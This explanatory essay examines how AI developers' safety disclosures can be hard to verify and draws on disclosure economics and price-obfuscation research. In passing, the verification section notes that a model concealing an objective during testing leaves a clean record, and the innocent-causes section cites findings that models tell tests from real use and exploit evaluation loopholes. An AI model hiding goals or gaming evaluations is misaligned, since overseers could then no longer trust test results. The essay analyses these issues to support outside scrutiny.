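# Obfuscation in AI developers' safety disclosures and its effect on outside verification

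## What AI developers publish about safety and what counts as obfuscation

Companies that build large AI models publish safety disclosures, which are public statements about the risks of those models. In them, a company reports which dangers it tested for, what the tests showed and which safeguards it put in place. Customers, governments and independent researchers use these disclosures to judge whether a model is safe enough to buy, permit or build on. They often have little other evidence, because companies do much of the testing internally, as Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

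A safety disclosure is obfuscated when readers cannot check whether it is accurate and the company could easily have written it so that they could. Even an accurate disclosure can be obfuscated. The word usually carries an accusation, so this definition excludes the many documents that are hard to check because the subject is hard or because someone had a good reason to leave something out.

### The documents

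The oldest of these documents is the model card, which machine-learning researchers proposed in 2019 as a short sheet to accompany a trained model and state its intended use, test results and limits. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces its growth into the system card, which also covers the product around the model, including its filters and usage restrictions, and the company's reasons for considering release acceptable. The developer's own staff write the system card and publish it when they release or substantially update a model. Developers use the two terms loosely, and Google DeepMind puts much of the same safety material into documents it calls model cards. The documents vary even more in size. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models ran to 124 pages, while Google DeepMind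 divided its account of Gemini 3 Pro among a short model card, a separate safety report and a methodology supplement.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which capabilities count as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by GovAI's count in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. A framework's readers include the company's own staff, who have to apply it, and outsiders who want to hold the company to it. The framework also sets the standards used in the system card. When OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model a "medium" risk overall, readers had to look up the scale in OpenAI's framework to know exactly what the rating meant.

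Risk reports are newer. Under version 3.4 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months instead of with each release. Each report covers all of the company's public models and certain models used only internally, and it must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. In-house experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. The public gets a redacted version, while at least 200 employees receive the full text.

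California now also requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new model. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer may include all of this in its system card instead of publishing a separate report.

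A developer or an outside investigator may write an incident report after something has gone wrong, either for the public or for a single agency. The California statute requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and these reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

### What buyers, regulators and researchers can see and test

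A single system card has to serve readers who want different things. Samadi notes that business customers look for assurance, policymakers for claims they can assess, and safety researchers for methods they can compare. These readers also differ in what they can test themselves.

A buyer reads the public documents, its contract and the vendor's answers to its questionnaire. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice also promise documentation to firms that build a model into their own products (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes machine-readable system cards from which a purchasing department could export a short assurance profile. A buyer can also try the product on its own tasks and count the errors. This gives real evidence about the product's ordinary behaviour, but poor evidence about rare and severe misuse, and none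 about what the model can do once someone removes the safeguards. Most buyers also cannot confirm that the model answering their requests is the one the developer evaluated. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) considers remedies for this, including cryptographic certificates, but they are still preliminary.

Regulators see documents that nobody else outside the company does. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer that has signed the European code sends the EU's AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before putting the model on the market. California's Office of Emergency Services receives periodic summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. But regulators may not be able to check what they receive. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer-protection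 agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate a complaint that a training data disclosure is misleading. Safety claims are unlikely to be easier to investigate. Some governments have specialist bodies that can run their own tests, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

Outside researchers tend to have the skill to check developers' safety claims but not the access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rest on public information and publicly available products. Researchers can rarely learn from these the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. A few organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, examine models before release under voluntary agreements whose terms the public seldom sees. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims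 Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) rank outside access on five levels, starting with watching a model's outputs, then reading the developer's documentation, and rising to examining the model's internal workings. They compared the access that seven laws and guidelines presuppose with the access that outside testers routinely get, and found that none of the seven had all its claims covered by the testers' access.

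### Verification as a chain

To verify a claim is to establish whether it is true using one's own evidence or access rather than the developer's word. For example, a company might write that its model gives no meaningful help to people who want to make a biological weapon. Outsiders can verify this claim only if four conditions are met.

The claim needs to specify whether "meaningful help" means help beyond a search engine or beyond a textbook, and whether the people helped are novices or trained chemists. Anthropic's framework is fairly definite about the people. It refers to those with a basic technical background and gives an undergraduate science degree as an example.

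A score is weak evidence unless the reader also knows how many people took part, what they had to do and for how long, which version of the model they used, and whether its safeguards were on.

Outside verifiers also need enough access to repeat the test, or to run one similar enough that a different result would be informative. For a public benchmark, this may take an afternoon and a paid account. For the weapons test, it takes laboratory expertise, a version of the model without its usual refusals, and permission.

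Finally, it must be possible for a test result to count against the safety claim. A low score is informative if the company named in advance the higher score at which it would have judged the model dangerous, but the test supports very little if no score would have changed the company's conclusion. Seth and Sankarapu emphasize a more difficult version of this problem. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as one without such an objective, so a clean record cannot establish that the objective is absent. They call a safety claim "fragile" when an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or when the evidence lacks the right structure to support the conclusion.

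A failure at one step of verification can't be offset by success at another. Even complete access to a model doesn't let an outsider check a claim that has no definite meaning. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tried to trace 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only what the developers had released alongside them, and judged 21% directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and missing access, which closely match the failures one would expect.

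Whether a claim is checkable depends on who is checking, since a regulator with the full file may be able to trace a claim to its evidence when no one else can. Verification also comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

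### Obfuscation and its neighbours

Obfuscation is a choice of wording, length, structure or detail that makes a claim harder to check than a feasible alternative would. A document can leave out something readers need to check the claim, or it can make them spend more time, skill or money extracting and checking what it contains.

The definition compares a document with a feasible alternative because every document is harder to check than some ideal one, and without a baseline they would all count as obfuscation. An alternative is feasible if the developer had the information when it wrote, could have published it without creating a danger or breaking the law, and could have done so at little cost compared with the testing itself. Other companies' documents are a good guide to what is feasible. Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model gave its assessment of the risk both before and after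 safeguards, which Samadi counts among the report's strengths. A company that has both assessments and publishes only one therefore cannot easily claim that nobody reports both. Proposals for common formats offer limited help. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a uniform layer for reporting test results but expressly leaves open whether a given score is good enough for safety, so a developer could adopt the format without stating a threshold.

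"Choice" here does not imply a plan. An author who writes "limited risk" out of habit has still chosen those words over others.

Obfuscation is distinct from falsehood, and either can occur without the other. A company that overstates its score on a public benchmark has made a false claim that anyone can expose by rerunning the benchmark. A claim that can't be checked may still be true, and Seth and Sankarapu write that "fragility is not falsehood". Reviewers can also doubt a method without doubting its conclusion. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the methodology of a risk report and still affirmed that the risk was low.

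Withholding means not publishing a piece of information. In an example from outside safety, *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as labour conditions, and found no evidence in the cards for 55% of the pairings of model and aspect. If a company has made no claim, there is nothing to check and so nothing to obfuscate. But withholding can also be obfuscation when the missing information is the support for a claim the company did publish. Leaving out a sample size, for instance, makes the published result harder to check. It matters a good deal whether the company marks the gap, because readers who see a redaction know not to treat the claim as established, but they may not notice an unmarked omission.

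Some safety disclosures are hard to check because their subject is hard. Estimating whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, for example, takes specialist judgement, and even clear writing would not let a non-specialist settle the question quickly. A developer has obfuscated only if it could feasibly have published a version that was easier to check.

### Effect and intent

People disagree about whether obfuscation requires intent. Some hold that to obfuscate is to try to hide something, so writing that is unclear by accident doesn't count. Ordinary usage tends to fit this view, and the charge of "safetywashing" usually does too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes safetywashing as creating an appearance of robust safety through disclosures that do little to improve it. Others hold that wording obfuscates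 if a feasible rewording would have let outsiders check the claim, whatever the company intended.

The two views require different evidence. To show purpose, an investigator would want drafts in which someone replaced a clear sentence with a vague one and gave a reason, internal messages, testimony from staff, or a confidential version that states plainly what the public version blurs. A pattern in the published text, such as precision about good results and vagueness about bad ones, is weaker evidence because many small, innocent editing decisions can produce the same pattern. To show effect, an investigator needs only the published document, a feasible rewrite with the same facts, and some competent readers. The investigator could give half the readers each version, then compare how long they take, whether they agree on what the claim means, and whether they can name a result that would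 refute it.

Anthropic's safety framework had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, but many readers took it for an unconditional promise to pause development under certain conditions. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the drafting of the third version acknowledged that it had been easy to get this impression and held Anthropic responsible for it. An insider wrote this account to defend the new version, but it is also an admission against the company's interest. It establishes that the framework's emphasis misled people but not that anyone intended this, and the caveat's presence in the text is some evidence against intent.

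California's legislators took a position between the two views. They prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is a test of effect, but exempted statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A careless statement is therefore not exempt just because the developer was sincere.

It makes sense to measure a disclosure's effect before asking about intent, because outsiders can observe the effect, while the evidence of intent mostly sits in company files. The effect also determines whether a buyer or a regulator can check the claim, since a vague sentence is no easier to test when its author meant well. And motive only becomes a question once someone has shown that a clearer version was feasible. The drawback of this order is that a finding of obfuscation does not by itself show whether the developer is to blame, even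 though the word can sound like an accusation.

Anthropic's own policy judges redactions by their effect rather than their motive. It counts a risk report as "significantly redacted" when someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The test's weakness is that the company's own officers, board and oversight trust apply it, and a positive result makes outside review compulsory only for models above a very high capability threshold.

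### Five test cases

The following cases are invented.

A developer might test whether its model helps novices with a dangerous biological procedure, then publish the conclusion but redact the tasks. That redaction is justified because publishing the tasks would be hazardous and there is no feasible alternative. But the developer could safely publish the number of participants, the comparison group and the score that would have caused alarm, so redacting those too would be obfuscation. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) similarly finds that using closed data in fairness testing is compatible with proper reporting if the developer documents the protocol and access restrictions well enough for others to judge how much confidence the result deserves.

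Whether a 200-page system card with a clear four-page summary counts as obfuscation depends on how hard it is to check a particular claim, not on length alone. If the summary points to the right page for each conclusion, the long card may be easier to check than a vague short one. The card would count as obfuscation if the summary didn't show readers where to look, or if a serious qualification appeared only on page 163. Samadi warns that length can itself make a report opaque, and that a comprehensive report can inspire confidence before readers understand its limits.

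A safety disclosure can be true but give no threshold, as in "In our tests the model showed limited ability to carry out cyberattacks." Suppose the model solved 6 of 40 tasks. The sentence is true, but the problem is that it would arguably also have been true at 3 or 15. If the company had set a threshold internally, leaving it out was obfuscation, since adding that one number would have fixed the problem. If it had no threshold, it could have published the 6 out of 40 and admitted that it had not decided what score would be alarming.

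A developer might report that its model refused 99% of harmful requests, and note in small type that the test ran with every filter on. Business customers can turn some of those filters off. An outsider could verify the narrow claim by repeating the test and getting 99% again. But readers will take the figure to describe the model as customers actually run it, and the test doesn't support that. This is obfuscation by selective detail if the company also had results for the weaker settings or could easily have obtained them. If it had not tested those settings and could not do so in time, saying so plainly would have been enough.

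The hardest case to judge is a card published in a hurry. A team finishes its tests two days before launch and publishes the results with half the methods missing. Readers cannot repeat the tests, so the effect is the same as if the team had meant to hide something. Whether a better version was feasible depends on whether one treats the launch date as fixed. Copying the methods out of somebody's notes might have taken a day, and the company could have moved the launch date it had set. It seems fairest to judge such a card once at launch and again later. At launch, the gap is an avoidable difficulty with an obvious innocent explanation. If the methods are still missing three months later, haste no longer explains it.

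### Innocent causes

Haste, security, trade secrets, legal advice and immature measurement are all ordinary reasons for a document to be hard to check. Anyone claiming obfuscation has to test that claim against each of these explanations, and each should leave different evidence.

The California statute permits redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and Anthropic's policy has a similar list that adds personal privacy. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, agree that many details are legitimately confidential. If security is the real reason for an omission, the missing material should be hazardous content or defences that an attacker could exploit, and a reviewer with clearance should find the omission sensible. Trade secrecy should explain missing details about architecture and training, but rarely a missing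 definition.

Legal advice affects the wording of a disclosure more than its content. Specific claims are easier to prove wrong than vague ones, so a cautious lawyer has reason to prefer words like "may" and "limited" throughout a draft. This caution should lead to about as much hedging of good news as of bad, so hedging that appears only on the bad news needs another explanation.

Immature measurement is probably the most important of these causes and the easiest to underrate. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. A company in that position may write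 vaguely because it knows nothing more exact, but it can still state clearly what it does not know. OpenAI did this in its o1 system card, warning that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk because better prompting or further training might bring out more capability.

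## When companies have reason to disclose clearly

A developer whose model did well in a safety test has a reason to publish the result in a form that outsiders can check. Economists argued in the early 1980s that firms with weaker results have a reason to disclose too. Once the best firm has disclosed, readers think less of the firms that have not, so the next best firm gains by disclosing, and so on down to the worst. If AI developers were under this pressure, obfuscation would fail, because readers would assume that an uncheckable claim hid a bad result. How much pressure they are under depends on premises that hold well for goods such as apples and diamonds but unevenly for AI models.

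### The unravelling argument

Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. The seller is not allowed to lie about the number, but he can be vague or say nothing. If he says the box contains at least six apples, it must contain exactly six, because if it held seven, he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the box must be empty. Buyers therefore assume the worst consistent with the seller's words, and a seller who foresees this states the true number.

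The argument holds only if disclosures are truthful, either because the law punishes lies or because buyers can check. Disclosure must also cost the seller nothing, and buyers must know that the seller has the information and be sceptical when the seller says nothing. The argument also assumes that buyers pay more for a fuller box, which is obvious in a market for apples.

Suppose five AI developers each sell a model, and the models have safety grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Each developer knows its own grade and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay a price equal to the grade they expect. If all five stay silent, buyers pay each of them the average, 3, so the developers with grades 4 and 5 do better by disclosing. The silent developers now have grades 1, 2 and 3, so buyers pay them 2 each, and the developer with grade 3 discloses. Buyers then pay the remaining two developers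 1.5 each, so the developer with grade 2 discloses too. The developer with grade 1 receives 1 whether or not it discloses. A buyer who worked through these steps in advance would pay a silent developer 1 from the start.

In his general proof, Grossman supposes that two sellers of different quality make the same statement, and that buyers pay a price between what the two products are worth. The better seller could then get more by proving his quality, so he would not have made that statement. Grossman chose to test the argument on a monopolist selling to strangers he will never meet again, because that seller has the most to gain from misleading people. The argument still held, so it does not depend on competition or reputation.

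Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman reveals everything that matters. Milgrom noted that his model lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as each reported fact, which is a much stronger condition than verifying the facts alone. He left open what would happen without it. He did examine a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts, and found that the salesman no longer discloses everything, even though the buyer is just as suspicious. The salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those.

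### When disclosure is costly

The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure keeps some firms silent even when their readers are perfectly rational. In his model, as Zhu explains in lecture slides, a manager releases news only if it is above a certain threshold, which falls as the cost of disclosure falls.

Suppose that proving a safety grade costs each of the five developers 0.6. Those with grades 4 and 5 still disclose, since they keep 3.4 and 4.4, more than the 3 that buyers would pay them if they stayed silent. The price buyers pay a silent developer then falls to 2, so the developer with grade 3 discloses and keeps 2.4. That price falls again to 1.5. The developer with grade 2 would keep only 1.4 by disclosing, so it stays silent, as does the developer with grade 1. If disclosure cost 1.2, the developer with grade 3 would stay silent as well.

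Silence is therefore weaker evidence than before, because a developer with a mediocre model may stay silent to avoid the expense of disclosing. But the outcome also depends on what buyers initially offered for silence. Had they offered only 1, the developer with grade 2 would have disclosed and kept 1.4, and the buyers' suspicion would have proved correct. Sceptical readers can get firms to disclose more, even when disclosure is expensive.

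Grossman concluded that when proof is free, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing useful to a law against lying. He thought a broad duty to disclose could do harm, because sellers afraid of lawsuits would publish an enormous amount and leave buyers to interpret it. He acknowledged that unravelling fails when disclosure is costly, and asked readers to treat his policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

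### When the firm may have nothing to disclose

Ronald Dye, another accounting theorist, showed in 1985 that unravelling is also incomplete if readers are unsure whether a firm has any information. A firm with bad news can then stay silent and pass for a firm with no news.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have never tested their models and cannot prove that they haven't. The other 50 have tested, and ten of them hold each grade from 1 to 5. Disclosure is free again, and an untested model has an expected grade of 3. If the developers with grades 1 and 2 stay silent, the silent group numbers 70 and has an average grade of about 2.57, so buyers pay 2.57 for a model from any silent developer. Developers with a grade of 1 or 2 therefore gain by staying silent, while those with a 3 or better gain by disclosing. Even if only ten of the 100 developers had not tested, and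 the other 90 were spread evenly across the grades, those with a grade of 1 would still stay silent and receive about 1.71.

The buyers in this example correctly infer that some silent developers are hiding bad results, and they discount the price accordingly, but they cannot tell which developers those are. Laboratory evidence broadly supports the theory. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, cite two earlier experiments in which senders might have had nothing to report, and describe the results as in line with the theory's predictions.

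### When readers trust silence too much

The premise that experiments have tested most directly is that readers are sceptical. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, recruited 324 people, a large majority of them undergraduates, for sessions at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired them anonymously and showed one member of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. Both players knew that all five numbers were equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or leave the message blank. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed higher.

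In this game, disclosure was free and always truthful, and receivers knew that the sender had seen the number. If receivers had also been fully sceptical, every sender with a 2 or higher would have reported it, and every receiver who saw a blank would have guessed 1.

The researchers ran three versions. In two, players got no feedback after each round. They kept the same role throughout in one of these and drew a new role each round in the other. In the third version, roles changed and both players saw the true number and the guess after every round.

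| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number behind a blank | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
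| Average guess on seeing a blank | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Most of the unravelling took place. Senders with a 4 or a 5 almost always reported, and receivers guessed well below 3 when they saw a blank. But without feedback, receivers still guessed about half a point too high, so a sender with a 2 did better by staying silent. Senders seem to have understood this. When Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards to estimate the average guess, those in fixed roles said 2.27, which was almost exactly right. Receivers understood senders less well. In the fixed-role version, they believed that 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42% had.

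Some receivers guessed too high for other reasons, such as confusion about the rules or a wish to be generous to the sender. Jin and colleagues estimated how common these reasons were from rounds in which the sender disclosed the number, where scepticism plays no part. They found far too little of either to explain receivers' guesses when they saw a blank.

Higher stakes didn't solve the problem. When the researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten for one further decision, receivers still earned about 9% less than the best guess would have earned them, compared with about 10% less before. Showing players how often everyone in their session had reported each number didn't help either. Feedback after every round worked, but slowly. The gap between the guesses and the hidden numbers hardly changed over the first 30 rounds, then almost vanished in the last 15, when receivers guessed 1.50 on average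 and the hidden numbers averaged 1.46. Over the same 15 rounds, receivers in fixed roles without feedback guessed 2.18 on average, while the hidden numbers averaged 1.59.

A blank message is a crude model of a system card, which discloses a great deal but omits other things. Farina and Leccese tested whether readers notice a gap more easily when something is disclosed beside it. They gave senders two secret numbers, each of which they could report or hide. Senders reported low numbers (1 or 2) 33.4% of the time, up from 16.5% when they had only one number, because they expected receivers to be more suspicious of whatever they left out. In fact, receivers were no more suspicious than before, and their guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3, the average of all the numbers a sender could have drawn.

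The subjects in these experiments were students guessing numbers for small sums, whereas procurement officers may have seen many vendors' documents and have colleagues to consult. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people learn than about how sceptical any particular group of readers is. They suggest that people learn from experience to distrust silence only if they repeatedly find out, soon afterwards, what was withheld.

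### Signalling and cheap talk

Some facts are too costly for any seller to prove. Grossman's example is a doctor who tells a patient, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." The patient can't check this, partly because "best" is unclear and partly because understanding the evidence might take four years of medical school.

A seller in this position can still do something that a worse seller would find too expensive. Economists call this signalling, and Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 using the example of education. Employers cannot see how talented an applicant is. If talented people find studying easier, a degree can be worth the effort for them but not for others, so employers can use it to identify them even if the course taught them nothing useful.

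Suppose a developer can let outside testers examine its model before release. This costs a safe firm 1, mostly in staff time. It costs an unsafe firm 4, because the testers are likely to find faults that delay the launch and damage sales. If granting access earns the public's trust, which is worth 3 to either firm, the safe firm would gain 2 and the unsafe firm would lose 1, so only the safe firm grants access. Outsiders can then infer from the decision that the model is safe, before they read any findings.

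Now suppose each firm can instead publish a pledge to put safety first, which lowers its payoff by 0.1. If outsiders trusted every firm that made the pledge, each firm would gain 2.9 by making it. Both would therefore make it, so outsiders could not use the pledge to tell the firms apart and would have no reason to trust a firm because of it.

Granting access signals safety only if trust is worth more than the safe firm would lose by granting it and less than the unsafe firm would lose. If a large government contract raised the value of trust to 5, the unsafe firm would grant access as well. The terms of access matter just as much. If the unsafe firm could pick its own testers, limit what they examine and block publication, its loss might fall from 4 to 2, and both firms would grant access. The public seldom sees these terms, so it often cannot tell how much a developer risked by agreeing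 to them.

Grossman proposed another way around the problem, in which the seller guarantees against something everyone can observe later. A carmaker cannot easily prove how well it builds its cars, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down. A buyer with a full warranty does not need to know how good the car is, and should be suspicious of a seller who offers less. In Spence's account, buyers have learned from experience with many sellers how warranties relate to quality, whereas Grossman's buyers face a single seller and ask why he would prefer to offer a weaker warranty. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers for outages or leaked data, but it could pay for a catastrophe only up to the limit of its assets and insurance.

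A statement is cheap talk if the speaker can make it without expense or penalty and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry some information if the speaker and the listener want similar things. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer knows the figure. A regulator wants to estimate it accurately, but the developer wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. The developer cannot credibly state an exact figure, because the regulator would expect it to exaggerate.

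The developer can, however, credibly say whether the figure is above or below 0.3. If it says "below", the regulator will estimate 0.15, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the regulator will estimate 0.65. A developer whose true figure is 0.2 would like the estimate to be 0.3, so it prefers 0.15 to 0.65 and tells the truth. No finer statement would be credible in this case. If the developer wanted an estimate 0.25 or more above the truth, no statement would carry information. The same is true of a developer that wants its model to look as safe as possible, so in the market with five grades, all five developers would claim a 5.

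### What carries over to AI safety

Developers' claims vary in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, and it is easy to confirm that a named outside group took part in an evaluation. The unravelling argument should work reasonably well for facts like these, so if a developer leaves out a standard score that its rivals publish, readers have good grounds to suspect a poor one. But most of the claims that Chaudhury tried to trace were harder to check. California's ban on materially false statements gives developers some reason to be truthful about such claims, though it can deter a false claim only if someone could show that it was false. Milgrom's stronger condition is even further from being met, because a developer may run hundreds of internal tests and the public has no way to confirm that a system card mentions all the important ones.

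Disclosure also usually has drawbacks, since it can reveal trade secrets, create legal exposure or pose security risks. In *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020) study firms whose disclosure costs rise with their information advantage over outsiders. Dangerous capabilities probably fit this description, since outsiders know least about them and the details are the most hazardous to publish. Jin and colleagues mention another deterrent from the earlier literature. A firm may hold back good news because disclosing it now would make a later silence harder to explain. For example, a developer that has reported a score for three models in a row will face questions if it omits the score for the fourth.

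Developers have stronger reasons to withhold some details than others, and a reader's scepticism should vary accordingly. If a developer redacts the tasks from a biological weapons test, the reader can infer little about the result from the redaction. But if the developer also omits the number of participants, the reader can fairly suspect that it was small.

The premise that the firm has the information is weaker. A developer knows its test results, but because measurement is still immature, it may not know how risky its model is. In Dye's terms, a silent developer may be hiding a bad result or may have no meaningful result. A developer that expects an alarming result therefore gains by skipping the test, as long as outsiders can't tell that it did. Jin and colleagues point to an argument from 1985 that sellers may choose not to collect data on quality so that nobody can later demand it.

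Outsiders can reduce this doubt without seeing any results. If a safety framework commits the developer to a particular test before every release, readers know the result should exist, so its absence from the system card is informative. A list of the tests a developer ran and did not run would have a similar effect. Publishing it would take little effort, and the developer could no longer excuse an omission by saying there was nothing to report.

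Readers' scepticism depends on feedback, and they get almost none about the gravest risks. Buyers soon learn how often a model gives wrong answers, and can hold this against a vendor that kept quiet about its error rate. But they will probably never learn whether the model could have helped someone make a weapon, because a dangerous model that nobody has misused looks the same to them as a safe one. Participants in the Harvard experiment needed more than 30 rounds of immediate correction to become properly suspicious of silence, and no buyer of AI models has had anything comparable for catastrophic risk. Specialists can partly make up for the lack of feedback by reasoning about a developer's incentives, as Grossman's ideal consumer does, but the experiments give little reason to expect ordinary buyers to do the same.

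Finally, buyers may not pay much for safety even when they can see it. Most victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic are not the developer's customers, so customers have limited reason to pay extra for a model that makes such events less likely. In the example with five developers, suppose buyers value each grade at 0.2 instead of 1 and disclosure still costs 0.6. If everyone is silent, buyers pay 0.6. The developer with the safest model could prove its grade and charge 1, but it would keep only 0.4 after the cost of disclosure, so it stays silent like the rest.

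## When companies have reason to make information costly to check

A company that publishes information can still affect its readers' processing costs, meaning the time, skill and money they need to use that information. Economists have studied these costs mostly in retail markets, where a firm that makes its prices hard to compare can often charge more. Their research explains why obscurity can be profitable even though customers dislike it, and when it is unprofitable. It is less certain how far this research applies to AI developers, because people don't read system cards to find the cheapest of several identical products.

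### Computer parts on Pricewatch

*Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) studies small online retailers that sold computer parts through Pricewatch, a price comparison site. The site listed offers from cheapest to most expensive, so shoppers could find the lowest price for a memory module in seconds. This threatened the retailers' profits, and many of them found ways to make the listed price less informative.

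In its early days, Pricewatch ignored shipping charges when it ranked offers, so some retailers listed a module at $1 and added $40 for "shipping and handling" at checkout. In response, Pricewatch capped the fee for standard ground delivery at $11 and added a column for shipping charges. Several retailers then left the column blank or entered a range, and one warned that orders with standard delivery might take two weeks to arrive. Other retailers attached poor terms to their cheapest goods, such as no warranty and a 20% charge on returns. Ellison and Ellison looked for the advertised prices on several retailers' own sites and sometimes couldn't find them.

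Many retailers also advertised a poor-quality module at a very low price, then tried to persuade shoppers who clicked on it to buy a better one with a higher markup. One site selected several upgrades by default, so shoppers had to read the options and untick boxes to avoid paying for them.

To measure the effects, the researchers recorded Pricewatch's listings every hour for about a year, starting in May 2000. They obtained sales and cost data from a retailer with two websites that sold the same low, medium and high grades of module. Pricewatch listed only the price of the low grade. The researchers then estimated how sales of each grade responded to its price and to the website's position on the Pricewatch list.

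In the category with the most precise estimates, a 1% increase in the price of the low grade reduced its sales by about 25%. Shoppers were much less sensitive to the prices of the better grades, which they had to visit the retailer's site to learn. A 1% increase reduced sales by 6.7% for the medium grade and 4.8% for the high grade. Demand for the low grade alone would suggest margins of only 3% to 6%, but the retailer's average markup on memory modules was about 12%.

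Ellison and Ellison found evidence for two explanations. One is that shoppers did not learn all the prices. Buyers of medium and high grade modules were more likely to choose whichever of the two websites ranked higher on Pricewatch for its low grade module, even after the researchers controlled for the price of the module bought. Fully informed shoppers would have no reason to do this. The other is that a very low advertised price attracts bargain hunters who will not upgrade. In the larger-capacity categories, the low grade made up 63% of a site's sales when it was first on the list, but only 35% when it was tenth. Retailers therefore had less to gain by undercutting each other.

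The sales data came from one firm, and no experiment varied how easy the same goods were to compare. People who want better memory may simply care less about price. In the other categories, the estimates for the better grades were also less reliable. But the results show that shoppers compared retailers very closely on the one price that Pricewatch made easy to compare, and that the retailer still earned more on the rest.

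### The collective-action problem

Firms may all earn more when customers find it hard to compare them, but if only one firm is obscure, it may just lose customers to a clearer rival. Ellison and Ellison describe this as a collective-action problem in *Search and Obfuscation in a Technologically Changing Retail Environment*.

Suppose two firms share 100 customers. If both are clear, each sells to 50 customers at a profit of $10 per customer and earns $500. If both are obscure, customers compare less, so profit per customer rises to $14 and each firm earns $700. If only one is obscure, 20 of its customers leave for the other. The obscure firm earns $420 from its remaining 30 customers, and the clear firm earns $840 from 70 customers at $12 each. Each firm therefore does better by being clear, whatever the other does, and both end up with $500.

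Mattress shops get around this problem because manufacturers give the same mattress a different name in each shop, so a customer can't easily compare prices, whichever shop she visits first. Firms without a common supplier would have to agree among themselves to be obscure, and firms that could do that would presumably just agree to charge more.

In the two-firm example, however, customers know which firm is obscure before they choose where to go. A firm is in a much better position if it can hide its obscurity until customers arrive.

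### How obscurity can pay for a single firm

*A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012) shows that a firm can gain by making its price slow to learn, without cooperation from its rivals and even if every customer is rational. In the model, several firms sell the same product. Each firm sets its price and decides how long customers will need to learn it, without seeing what the others have chosen. Some customers then learn every price at no cost, as an expert who follows the market might. The rest visit firms one at a time in random order. After each visit, they either buy from a firm they have already visited or go on to another. They cannot tell how long a firm's price will take to learn until they visit.

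Each visit takes some unavoidable time, plus any time the firm adds. The added time is the obfuscation, and it might come from extra web pages before the final price, a long sales talk, or a schedule of bank fees that takes an hour to work through. The time could also be the time a customer needs to learn the product's quality, which makes the model more relevant to AI.

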